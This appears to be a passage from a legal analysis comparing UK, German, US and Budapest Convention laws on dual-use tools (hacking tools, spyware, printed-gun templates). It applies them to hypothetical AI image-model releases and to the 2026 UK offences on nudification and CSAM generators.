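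This version is not designed for abuse, so the first fault element would fail. The second would apply if the releaser had posted the file in reply to a request for nudes of her, because the reply would be evidence of intention. Without something like that, the prosecution would have very little evidence of intention. An offence modelled on section 7 could therefore encourage releasers to drop the sexual tags without making the files much less harmful.

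The reworded section would probably cover Release B, the model fine-tuned to undress people in photographs. Its releaser could again point to adults who edit pictures of themselves, and the Act does not say whether an article must be designed only, or mainly, for crime. Release C, the general-purpose model republished without its safeguards, is more likely to fall outside the section, because knowing that some people will misuse a model is different from knowing that it is designed for misuse. But section 7 also covers articles "adapted" for crime, and a prosecutor could argue that removing the safeguards adapted the model in this way. The releaser would reply that the change was meant to stop the model refusing lawful requests.

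### Templates for printed guns

Parliament has since applied the article model, with a weaker fault element, to another kind of digital file, blueprints for 3D-printed guns. When PoliticsHome reported on an MP's campaign against these guns, it was still legal to download and possess the blueprints. The Home Office promised to criminalise supplying them, and owning them intending that someone use them for crime.

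The resulting offence is not among the measures in the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. That Act bans other articles, including electronic devices for stealing vehicles and "SIM farms", machines that hold many SIM cards and can send scam texts in bulk. It also creates the offences on image generators. The factsheet describes the one on nudification tools with the same four verbs as section 7: making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply.

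Section 52 of the *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* covers four kinds of article: templates for printing any part of a firearm, tablet presses, machines for filling capsules, and hidden compartments in vehicles. A template can be information in any form, so a digital file counts. It need not be designed for crime, as long as someone could use it with a 3D printer to make a gun part. The section did not take effect when the Act became law in December 2025, and the official text still marked it as prospective in early 2026.

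Possessing, importing, making, adapting or supplying one of these articles is an offence if the circumstances give rise to a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it in connection with a serious offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The prosecution therefore starts with what a reasonable person would suspect, not what the defendant knew. The defendant has a defence if they neither intended nor suspected such use. They only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, so this is not a full reverse burden. The prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

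Ministers can add articles to the list by regulation if they see a significant risk that people will use them in serious offences. They could in principle add adapters, although the images would also have to involve an offence on a separate statutory list of serious crimes. Release A would then be easier to prosecute than under a reworded section 7, because its tags would give rise to suspicion and its releaser could not easily claim to have suspected nothing.

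The same test would be much harsher on Release C. A tablet press seller can ask who the buyer is and refuse a doubtful order, but someone who publishes a model cannot vet the people who download it. If 100,000 people do, it is reasonable to suspect that at least one will commit a serious offence. A releaser who had thought about this at all would have suspected it too, and so would have no defence. Suspicion is a workable fault element for a short list of unusual objects, but if the list included general-purpose models, the offence would cover nearly everyone who publishes a popular one.

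## Hacking tools and spyware

Lawmakers had to deal with dual-use software, which has both lawful and criminal uses, long before people could download image models. A port scanner, for example, lists the services on a computer that accept connections from outside. Network administrators run it to find weak points before intruders do, and intruders run it to find a way in. A law against supplying hacking tools needs a test that separates criminal programs from ordinary ones like this. The test in the main treaty on cybercrime is what the maker mainly designed the tool for. In UK law it is how the supplier expects people to use the tool, in German law it is the developer's visible purpose, and in the US law on spying devices it is what the device is most useful for.

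### The Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty. Countries that join it agree to create certain offences in their own law. Articles 2 to 5 cover breaking into computers, intercepting data, damaging data and disrupting systems. Article 6 covers producing, selling or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of those crimes, with the intent that someone use it that way.

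The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* explains why the drafters chose the word "primarily". They considered covering only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but thought prosecutors could rarely prove this, presumably because a defendant can nearly always name some lawful use. They also considered covering every device and making guilt depend on intent alone, but rejected that as too broad. Under the compromise, a court examines both the device and the defendant's intent, and the drafters expected "primarily" alone to exclude most dual-use devices.

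Article 6 requires that the supplier directly intend the criminal use, so knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. It also exempts tools for authorised testing, so a company commits no offence by writing a password cracker to check its clients' systems with their permission.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers a wide range of conduct. Posting a hacking program online counts as making it available, and the drafters meant the phrase to include compiling links to such programs. Countries can opt out of most of the article, but not the part on selling or distributing passwords. The UK and Germany both legislated on hacking tools but chose quite different tests.

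### The UK offence and the word "likely"

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in 2006. It has no equivalent of "primarily". According to the statutory text, *Computer misuse offences*, it applies to "any article", which includes programs and data as it does in the Fraud Act, and the maximum sentence is two years. A person commits an offence by:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, intending that someone use it to commit a computer misuse offence or to help commit one;
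- supplying or offering to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way; or
- obtaining an article in order to use it in that way, or with a view to its supply for such use.

The offence based on belief caused the most argument. It does not apply to a programmer who writes an intrusion tool and keeps it, but it may apply if she publishes it. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack the companies' own systems, depend on published tools, and the people who write those tools know that criminals download them too. Peers objected to the word "likely" while the bill was in the House of Lords, but the government kept it and left its meaning to be explained in guidance for prosecutors. The Computer Crime Research Center's *UK prepares prosecutors for amended computer crime law* reported that security professionals were still worried when the guidance appeared.

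The word "likely" in the Act could refer to a program as a whole or to each copy of it. Suppose 10,000 people download a scanner and 50 of them use it to break into computers. Somebody was almost certain to misuse the program, but the chance that any particular copy would be misused was only 0.5 per cent. The first reading puts the developers of nearly every popular security tool at risk, while the second puts almost none of them at risk. The Act's wording slightly favours the second reading, since each download looks like a separate supply of an article, but a prosecutor could reply that a public post is a single offer to everyone.

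The Crown Prosecution Service's current guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to look at what the article does and what thought, if any, the suspect gave to who would use it, but it does not settle the question. Sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is different from posting it openly. The supplier must believe that misuse is likely, and suspicion is not enough. Prosecutors should also consider whether the developer made the article to commit computer misuse, whether the article is widely sold through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, whether it has a large installed base, and how the context of the crime compares with its original purpose.

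These factors are sensible, but some of them suit commercial software better than free files. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, pointed out when the first guidance came out that much software is free, so it is not very useful to ask whether a tool is on sale (quoted by the Computer Crime Research Center). The same is true of models on a public host, and their download counts are a poor substitute for an installed base. The guidance is also unclear about design, because one factor is whether the developer made the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence, and a program can have a main purpose that is not its only one.

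The sentencing cases in the guidance are of little help in sentencing someone who only publishes a tool. Lewys Martin received two years for several offences, including one under section 3A, but he had also attacked the websites of two universities and a police force. Mudd wrote and sold a program that overwhelms websites with traffic, which was used in 1.7 million attacks. He had carried out some of them himself, and the Court of Appeal set his sentence at 21 months. If a tool is also used for fraud, prosecutors can use section 7 of the Fraud Act, which carries a much longer maximum sentence than section 3A.

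### A program's purpose in German law

Germany implemented the Convention in 2007 with section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by producing, obtaining, selling, distributing or otherwise making accessible a program whose "purpose" is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year at first and is now two.

While the bill was before the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the legal scholar Stuckenberg warned that a program's mere suitability for crime must not be enough to bring it within the offence, since people can commit computer crimes with harmless everyday programs. The government gave assurances that the offence did not cover dual-use tools, but it also said that crime need only be one of a program's objective purposes. The Bundestag's legal committee preferred the Convention's narrower test, under which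 crime must be the main purpose.

The leading decision on the section is the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The Bundesverfassungsgericht is Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, and three people had asked it to strike the offence down:

- The manager of a security firm tested clients' networks with ordinary analysis tools and with malicious programs from anonymous hacking forums.
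- A professor in Berlin gave his students security tools and put them on his home page, where anybody could download them. He assumed that a few students misused them.
- A Linux user had a well-known port scanner on his computer and feared that installing it was a crime.

The court rejected all three challenges, but only because it read the offence so narrowly that none of the complainants risked prosecution. It held that the developer must have written or modified the program with the intention of using it for the listed crimes, and that there must be objective signs of this intention, such as the program's design or marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. A program is not covered merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The judges noted that "purpose" ordinarily means what somebody is trying to achieve, and that the legislature had referred to suitability in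 the Code's counterfeiting provisions. Reading "purpose" to include suitability would have broken the constitutional rule that people must be able to tell from a statute what is criminal.

The professor's tools and the Linux user's scanner were therefore outside section 202c. The security firm's malicious programs probably met the definition, but the manager obtained them for tests his clients had authorised, so he was not preparing a crime.

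Two computing associations had told the court that programs have no definite purpose. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, said that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which it is used. The ruling avoids this problem by looking to the developer's intention, but the results can be odd. A tool written by an honest developer seems to fall outside the offence even if a stranger later advertises it on a criminal forum. The offence still covers a program written for crime when most of its users are now researchers, who then have to rely on the fault element to avoid liability.

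That fault element is weaker than the Convention's. Most German commentators think a supplier need only expect criminal use and accept it, even without wanting it, and the court decided the case on that assumption. It added that such acceptance is easy to infer when somebody distributes a malicious program to a group too large to keep track of, for example by posting it freely on the internet. This may be the most important part of the ruling for people who release AI models, because most of them distribute their files by public upload, and a German court could treat the upload itself as evidence of intent if the file met the narrow definition.

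### Spyware and remote access in the United States

US federal law has prohibited trade in eavesdropping equipment since 1968. Section 2512 of Title 18 of the US Code applies to anyone who intentionally sends, makes or possesses a device "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years. "Having reason to know" means that a seller may be guilty without having considered what an obvious spying device was for.

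Congress had disguised listening devices in mind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as wristwatches, staplers and cigarette packs. According to the legislative history, the prohibition does not cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. These can also pick up a private conversation, but they are not designed to hide that they are microphones.

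The section separately makes it a crime to publish an advertisement that promotes the use of a device for secret interception, even if the device is mainly useful for something else. This covers a seller who recommends an ordinary product to people who want to spy.

Modern prosecutions under the section have concerned phone apps. Hammad Akbar, a Danish citizen, ran the companies behind StealthGenie, which monitored calls, texts and videos on other people's phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *First Ever US Spyware Conviction as Danish Man Pleads Guilty* reported that customers could install the app secretly and that its advertising called it completely untraceable. Prosecutors said that such apps were "expressly designed for use by stalkers and domestic abusers" (quoted in *Man charged with selling smartphone spying software* (2014)). Information Age's *Hammad Akbar*, however, describes his products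 as monitoring apps for parents, businesses and individuals. He pleaded guilty in 2014. According to VOA, this was the first conviction for advertising and selling a mobile spyware app, and the court fined him $500,000 and ordered him to hand over the app's source code.

The next stalkerware seller to be convicted, more than eleven years later, was Bryan Fleming, who ran pcTattletale from Michigan. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes the evidence against him. His website warned customers not to use the app unlawfully but also promoted it for catching cheating partners, and a company video called it "completely undetectable by the user of the phone". An undercover agent posed as a marketer, and Fleming sent the agent advertising banners. The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to install the app on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to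 help. When a real customer worried that her boyfriend would notice the payment on his card statement, Fleming told her it could appear as a "generic computer scan".

The maker of the stalkerware pcTattleTale pleaded guilty in January 2026 to one count under section 2512. In April a judge sentenced him to supervised release and a $5,000 fine, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case* reports that investigators focused on him because he worked from inside the United States. Their investigation had started with more than 100 websites.

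Parents may lawfully monitor a young child's phone in many circumstances, so monitoring apps can have lawful uses. Both sellers pleaded guilty, so no jury had to weigh those uses against the unlawful ones. But both apps hid themselves from the phone's user, a feature that a stalker needs but a parent may not, and both sellers had advertised it. Given his emails, Fleming's written warning was very weak evidence in his favor.

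NanoCore, a remote access tool, was harder to classify. Such tools let someone control another person's computer from a distance, and IT departments use them to repair laptops in other buildings. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, sold NanoCore for $25. IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?* reports that he sold it on a hacking forum between 2012 and 2016. The program could also steal passwords and secretly turn on webcams, and buyers used it to infect or try to infect tens of thousands of computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018). Huddleston also ran licensing software that helped another man distribute malware to 3,000 people.

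Federal law has no general equivalent of the UK's section 3A article offence, so prosecutors charged Huddleston with aiding and abetting his customers' intrusions. The Hacker News (2018) called the case a rare example of a charge against someone who had not used the malware. Huddleston pleaded guilty, admitting that he intended people to use his products maliciously, and received 33 months in prison.

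The place of sale probably mattered as much as the program. If Huddleston had sold a similar tool to school IT departments, without the password theft and hidden webcam access, prosecutors would have struggled to show that he meant to help criminals. They could also point to real intrusions. A prosecutor would lack both kinds of evidence for Release B, the model that undresses people in photographs, because it sits on a public host among lawful models and its releaser never learns what anyone does with it.

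### Do these laws discourage security research?

Finding a flaw in software often involves writing a program that exploits it. Publishing that program lets other people check their own systems, but attackers can use it too. Security researchers therefore object that laws on hacking tools discourage careful people, who worry about prosecution, but have little effect on criminals. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that section 202c made defensive work harder without significantly reducing criminals' access to malicious software, which they could obtain from abroad.

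There is good evidence that security researchers worry about prosecution. CyberUp, a coalition that campaigns to reform the UK's Computer Misuse Act, found in 2020 that 80 per cent of security professionals feared prosecution for doing their jobs, Computer Weekly reports. Supporters of reform told the UK Parliament that 71 per cent of threat intelligence researchers in their 2023 survey worried about breaking the Act by accident. They also said that two-thirds of respondents to the Home Office's call for evidence thought the Act gave legitimate security work too little protection.

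These figures are weaker evidence of what researchers do, because they measure worry and opinion and come largely from campaigners or from people who chose to answer a consultation. To show how much work the law prevents, a survey would have to ask which projects people had abandoned and why. The Berlin professor told the court that he had to choose between dropping part of his course and risking prosecution, but he was apparently still teaching it.

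Most of the complaints are also about a different offence. CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* criticises section 1 of the Act, which prohibits even well-intentioned unauthorised access to a computer. A researcher who looks inside a criminal's server to trace an attack may break section 1 without supplying a tool to anyone. Similarly, in Germany, a draft report of a Bundestag (2013) inquiry found that security firms and universities were still uncertain four years after the ruling, but it recommended studying how the offence of unauthorised access affected the search for security flaws.

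The claim that tool offences in particular have suppressed research is therefore plausible but not well supported. It is stronger for section 3A than for section 202c, because a UK publisher must predict how a court will interpret "likely". CyberUp complained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that guidance was no substitute for clear law. Even if prosecutors take a sensible view of the public interest today, a researcher cannot be sure that they will take the same view next year.

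The UK government has accepted part of this criticism. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", which CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) called a major breakthrough. In February 2026 MPs debated a clause to reform the Act. According to an expert cited in the debate (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*), more favourable laws in the US and Israel had made those countries more resilient to attack. In May the government included changes to the Act in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws.

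The details disappointed many researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published that month, reported that the defence would apply only to scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to do the work themselves, be British and hold a particular accreditation, which only about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the profession had. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. In September 2026 the official page for the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* showed no new defence.

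Under these plans, a defence would not protect people who publish tools. Scanning a system raises questions under section 1, whereas a researcher who posts a program that others misuse would still depend on the meaning of "likely" and on the prosecutor's judgment.

### The four tests applied to Release B

None of these laws currently covers Release B, because undressing someone in a photograph does not involve hacking a computer or intercepting a message. But a legislature could adapt any of the tests to intimate image abuse, as it could section 7 of the Fraud Act. Consent would be a problem under all of them. Spyware that hides from the phone's user gives a court some reason to think the user has not agreed to it, but Release B has no such feature and works the same way on a picture of the person running it as on a picture of their colleague.

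**The Budapest Convention.** A court would have to decide whether the model was designed primarily for making images without consent. The person who released it would argue that it removes clothing from any picture and that consent is the user's responsibility. The court might well reject this argument if the training captions or sample images suggested that the targets were unwilling. Even then, the prosecution would need to prove direct intent. Someone who posted the file, gave no advice on using it and did not care what happened next would have a good chance of acquittal.

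Under section 3A, the prosecution could avoid arguing about design, but it would have to prove that the releaser believed people were likely to use the model on others without consent. The guidance factors mostly support that conclusion, since the releaser posted the file openly, its function is obvious and it has no established professional market. The choice between the two readings of "likely" would probably matter little here, because a large share of the copies could plausibly be misused, but it would matter a great deal for Release C, the general-purpose model, which perhaps only a small share of users would misuse.

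Under Section 202c, the court would look for the releaser's own criminal purpose in the model or its marketing, because the releaser fine-tuned Release B. A page inviting users to undress their classmates would be enough. Criminal purpose would be much harder to prove if the page had a neutral title, because the releaser could argue that the model was merely suitable for abuse, and under the 2009 ruling even special suitability is not enough. If the court found a criminal purpose, the public upload would be strong evidence that the releaser had accepted the misuse. Someone who later re-uploaded the file could also be guilty, but the purpose would still have to come from the person who trained the model.

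Section 2512 is probably the worst test for the releaser. An adult who wants a nude picture of themselves can take one with a phone, so the model is most useful to someone who cannot get a real picture, usually because the person in the photograph has not agreed to one. The "having reason to know" standard would also make it difficult for the releaser to claim never to have thought about this. Under an equivalent of the advertising offence, a person who promoted Release C for undressing strangers could be guilty even if the model was mainly useful for other things.

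## The UK offences on image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that deal with image models, which Parliament did not have in mind when it wrote its laws on fraud articles and hacking tools. Section 66I covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults and came into force on 29 June 2026. Section 46A covers tools for making CSAM and has a longer maximum sentence, but it was not yet in force in late August. Both offences punish people for making or supplying a "thing", but the prosecution would have to prove different facts about what the thing is for.

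### Section 66I: fake intimate images of adults

The first offence is to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The solicitor Helen Holder explains that a purported intimate image appears to be a photograph or film of an adult and shows them in an intimate state. A real photograph does not count. The Act also amends a definition elsewhere in the 2003 Act, apparently to exclude pictures of imaginary people. A model that could produce nudes only of invented people should therefore fall outside the offence, but few image models are likely to be that limited.

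A generator is a thing for creating "or facilitating the creation of" these images, and a thing includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". Release A, the adapter trained on photographs of one named woman and tagged with sexual terms, is information in electronic form, though its releaser might argue that it is only a list of numbers. It also facilitates the creation of images of the woman by giving a base model her likeness, even though the base model makes the picture. The word "service" covers app operators, who let customers use a model without giving them a copy.

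Read literally, these words cover much more than models. A written guide to making fake nudes is information in electronic form, and so is a folder of captioned photographs prepared for training. The ministers who introduced the offence spoke of apps, websites, AI models and bots. A court might be reluctant to call a document a generator, but the wording does not exclude documents.

Under section 66I, the test for "for use as" is whether a reasonable person, considering "all the circumstances", would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. The circumstances presumably include the file's title and tags, the sample images, the site where it appeared and what the model does. The prosecution does not have to prove what the releaser wanted or expected, which avoids the argument about intention that the phrase would normally lead to, as it did under the Fraud Act.

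The offence applies even if generating intimate images is not the tool's main purpose. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who introduced it in the House of Lords, said that it applies "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 2 March. The Budapest Convention's test for hacking tools, by contrast, depends on the word "primarily". The UK offence would probably cover a photo editor with fifty ordinary functions and one that undresses people, but a test like the Convention's probably would not.

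However, the test is a model's apparent purpose, not its capability. Many models can produce a nude if a user tries hard enough, and a reasonable person would not conclude that everyone who publishes such a model is supplying it for that use. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the offence "deals with intentionality" and would miss general-purpose software whose makers had not bothered to add protections. She was probably right that it would miss much general-purpose software but wrong about intention, which the section does not mention.

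Levitt did not correct her, but replied that it is very rare to criminalise something done by accident and that strict liability offences, which do not require proof of a guilty mind, are unpopular in criminal law. A week earlier, her own department had called section 66I a strict liability offence in the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The memorandum is closer to the wording of the section, although "strict liability" makes the offence sound simpler to prove than it is. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt both that the release happened and how it would look to a reasonable person.

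### Where consent comes in

Section 66I does not require the prosecution to prove anything about consent. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the two ministers in charge of the Bill, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the section would capture all intimate image generators, whether or not people used them for consensual images. Consent matters only to the defence, for which the defendant must prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to make such images without the consent of the person shown.

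This means the prosecution does not have to prove a lack of consent, which it would have to do under a reworded Fraud Act. When someone publishes a model that works on any photograph, nobody has chosen a photograph yet, so the court has no particular person's consent to examine. Under section 66I, the court can instead examine what the supplier did about consent. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice argued that defendants know what steps they took, and that making prosecutors disprove the defence would greatly limit their ability to bring cases.

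The drawback is that, before any defence is considered, the offence covers some harmless conduct. An adult performer who trains an adapter on her own photographs and keeps it on her laptop has made a generator, and her defence is that nobody else can use it. If she sells the adapter to fans so that they can make pictures of her, the defence fits badly, because it concerns steps to prevent images made without consent and she consents to all the pictures her fans make. The section has no exception for her, although a sensible prosecutor would never charge her and a court would probably find a way to acquit her.

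Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence under section 66I. Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of pornography, proposed banning possession of software whose primary purpose was to make sexual images of people without their consent. Levitt refused because another section already makes it a crime to create such an image, and because many people use these tools through a website without possessing anything. A ban on possession would have treated someone who downloaded a model differently from someone who used the same model online. That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to CSAM generators, which the government decided to ban people from possessing.

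### Release B under section 66I

Release B is a straightforward case. Its releaser adapted a base model by fine-tuning it to undress people in photographs, and offered the result to the public. The file is information in electronic form, and its output looks like a photograph of an adult without clothes. A prosecutor could prove all of this by downloading the model, testing it if the law allowed, and tracing the account that posted it.

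Giving the page a neutral title would do little to help the releaser here, because a reasonable person would also consider what the model does, though it could have been a good defence under the German law on hacking tools. Consent is relevant only to the defence, even if the releaser points out that some adults edit pictures of themselves. A line on the download page telling users to get permission is hardly "all reasonable steps", and it is doubtful whether any steps could be enough once strangers have their own copies.

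Release B's publisher would therefore probably be guilty. The prosecution would not need to prove that there was an end user or a victim, or produce messages like those that showed what the sellers of phishing kits and spyware knew.

If the releaser posted the model in 2025, making it was not an offence under this section at the time. But if it was still available after 29 June 2026, a prosecutor could argue that the releaser was still offering it and supplied it again with each download. This argument seems sound if the releaser still controls the account, but it is weaker if they deleted the file and others kept copying it.

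The law is less clear for someone who re-uploads the model. Suppose they copy 500 files from an archive, including Release B, and know only the file names. Section 66I has no defence for people who did not know what they were supplying. If "all the circumstances" include what the file does, the re-uploader could be guilty even without realising that the file was a generator. If they include only what the re-uploader could have noticed, a meaningless file name might lead to an acquittal. The second reading is fairer, and the wording gives it some support because the jury must consider what the person was doing as well as what the file was. No reported decision appears to have settled the point.

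Section 66I also deals fairly well with the version of Release A that was trained on ordinary portraits and labelled only with the woman's name, which a reworded Fraud Act would probably miss. A jury could consider where the file appeared and what else the account had posted. If it was one of 80 sexual models, a reasonable person might well conclude that it was for making nudes. If the same file appeared on a fan site beside pictures of the woman in a spacesuit, they probably would not.

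### Section 46A: tools for making CSAM

MPs examined section 46A in committee in April 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2025), before the government published section 66I in February 2026. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders were fine-tuning ordinary models to produce CSAM, sometimes of a particular child, and selling the results. Making or sharing the images was already a crime, but the models were legal. The IWF had found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

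One branch of the offence covers making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images", where CSA stands for child sexual abuse. The other covers possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. "Thing" has the same meaning as in section 66I, so it includes adapters. Because possession is enough, police who found such an adapter on a laptop would not need to find any images.

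The images include indecent photographs of children, computer-made pictures that look like photographs, and "prohibited images", which the Crown Prosecution Service describes as covering cartoons, manga and drawings. Scotland and Northern Ireland have parallel offences in the same Act, but the Scottish one leaves out prohibited images. A model that produced only drawings could therefore be illegal to possess in England but legal under the Scottish offence.

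A person who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possesses or supplies one also has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The re-uploader with 500 unexamined files could use this defence, though a suggestive file name might defeat it. Oddly, the less serious offence has no explicit defence for an ignorant supplier.

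### Does "made or adapted for use" mean purpose or function?

Section 46A has no reasonable-person test. A court will have to decide whether being "made or adapted for use" for creating CSAM depends on what the model's maker intended or on how well the model does it. In most cases, both readings will lead to the same result. If someone fine-tunes a model on images of abuse and advertises what it can produce, its purpose and function are both clear.

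The choice affects someone who fine-tunes a model to make pornography of adults and later finds that it readily produces sexual images of children too. That person has committed the offence if the model's function is enough. If the offence depends on the maker's purpose, they commit it only if they then adapt the model to produce those images.

The law on weapons gives some support to the function reading. Since 1953, it has been an offence to carry in public, without a good excuse, an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury". In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that flick knives always meet this description because of the kind of thing they are, so the prosecution did not have to show what the manufacturer of a particular knife intended. A court could treat a model with an obvious speciality in the same way. This would help prosecutors, because the person who trained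 a model is often anonymous.

But the purpose reading probably fits section 46A better. The defence of not knowing applies to people who possess or supply a generator, not to those who make one. That makes sense if making a thing "for use" already involves a purpose, because a maker with that purpose can hardly be ignorant of it. On the function reading, a maker who had no idea what the model could do would face five years in prison without that defence. English courts presume that Parliament requires a guilty mind for serious offences unless the statute clearly provides otherwise, and section 46A does not.

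According to the Home Office factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models "specifically to enhance their ability to create child sexual abuse material". The factsheet's statement that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" is too broad, because the section has no exemption for developers and it targets some of them. It is safer to say that a company does not commit the offence just because offenders misuse its general-purpose model.

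Perhaps the best reading is that the maker's purpose decides whether a model is a CSA image-generator, but a jury may infer that purpose from the model's function, training data and description. On that reading, the file would keep its status when other people copied it. A person who downloads an ordinary image model intending to make CSAM would not possess a generator until they or someone else had adapted it.

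Several peers thought this too narrow. Lord Russell, an independent peer, called models designed for CSAM "the tip of the iceberg", and another supporter of tougher rules said the Bill did not cover general-purpose models that people could easily manipulate (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Kidron proposed requiring online services to assess the risk that people would use them to make CSAM, and to agree steps to reduce it within 14 days. The government opposed the amendment, promising instead to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act, and the Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers authorise people to test models for these abilities but does not require testing.

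### Commencement and police guidance

Section 66I took effect on 29 June, but the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 46A as prospective on 25 August, meaning that ministers had not yet brought it into force. Some summaries could give the impression that both offences are in force. For example, *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, said that the Act would take effect on 29 June.

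Section 66I can fill only part of the gap, because a purported intimate image must appear to show an adult. Prosecutors could use it against the supplier of a model that undresses people of any age, but not against the supplier of one that makes only images of children. Until section 46A takes effect, they would have to charge the second supplier with encouraging or assisting a crime, or base the case on any abusive images they found.

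The police also had to wait for guidance on section 66I. In the March debate, Levitt had argued against bringing the new offences into force immediately, because police and prosecutors needed time to prepare. Section 66I took effect two months after the Act became law, but the Home Office did not publish its ten-page police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October. The guidance is non-statutory, so it cannot change what the section means. Even if it recommends a narrower approach than the section's wording allows, a releaser has no guarantee that a court will agree.

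### The two offences side by side

| | Section 66I | Section 46A |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Fake intimate images of adults | CSAM, including drawings and cartoons |
| Conduct | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | The same, plus possessing |
| What makes the thing a forbidden one | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for use as a generator | Somebody made or adapted it for use in creating CSAM |
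| Main defence | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | Not knowing and having no cause to suspect (not open to makers) |
| Maximum sentence | Three years | Five years |
| Company officers | Guilty if they consented or connived | The same |
| Acts abroad | UK nationals, companies and associations | The same |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |

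Under the rule on company officers, a director is guilty alongside the company if they agreed to the offence, or knew about it and let it happen. Neglect alone is not enough. Under section 66I, a director who paid no attention to what the company published may therefore avoid liability, even though a hobbyist who publishes a model alone may be guilty without having thought about its purpose. Section 250 of the Act makes it easier to convict the company itself, because a company is now liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, as Kingsley Napley explains.

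The offence has limited reach abroad. A British citizen or a company incorporated in the UK that uploads Release B from Spain commits the offence as if the upload had taken place in England. This rule generally does not cover a Spanish citizen in Spain. To convict that person, prosecutors would have to argue that letting people in England download a file is offering to supply it there, and would then have to get the suspect to England. Bertin complained that the offence would miss software made overseas. Levitt accepted that limited jurisdiction was a drawback of criminal offences and said that regulation could reach much further.

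### Should an objective test be enough?

The tests probably differ because only adults can consent to a fake nude. A tool for making CSAM has no lawful use outside investigation and authorised testing, so Parliament could punish anyone who knowingly possesses it. A tool that undresses adults has some lawful uses, and its supplier can always claim to have intended only those. If the prosecution had to prove intention, a supplier could prepare that defence in advance by adding a neutral title and a warning about consent.

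An objective test makes this sort of disguise much less useful. It also gives suppliers a reason to think about what they are publishing, whereas a test based on knowledge can reward people who avoid finding out. English law already uses objective tests for some serious conduct. For example, a motorist commits dangerous driving by falling far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, even if they believe they are driving well. Kidron made a similar point when she told Levitt that a company that accidentally poisons children's food is not excused.

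The usual objection is that carelessness should not be a serious crime. For example, a programmer might publish a free model that shows shoppers how underwear would look on them. The 2003 Act's definition of an intimate state can include a person wearing only underwear, so the model would generate purported intimate images, as the programmer intended. He might assume that people will upload pictures of themselves and never consider that they could upload pictures of their colleagues. His only fault would be failing to take precautions, but he could go to prison for up to three years. If sentenced to at least 12 months, he would also have to register with the police as a sex offender.

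English courts have taken this kind of objection seriously. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread, causing about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their arson convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to ask whether an ordinary adult would have seen the risk, rather than whether the boys had. The programmer is further from the harm than the boys were, because someone else must decide to misuse his model before anyone suffers. Ashworth and Zedner think the case for requiring intention is strongest in this situation.

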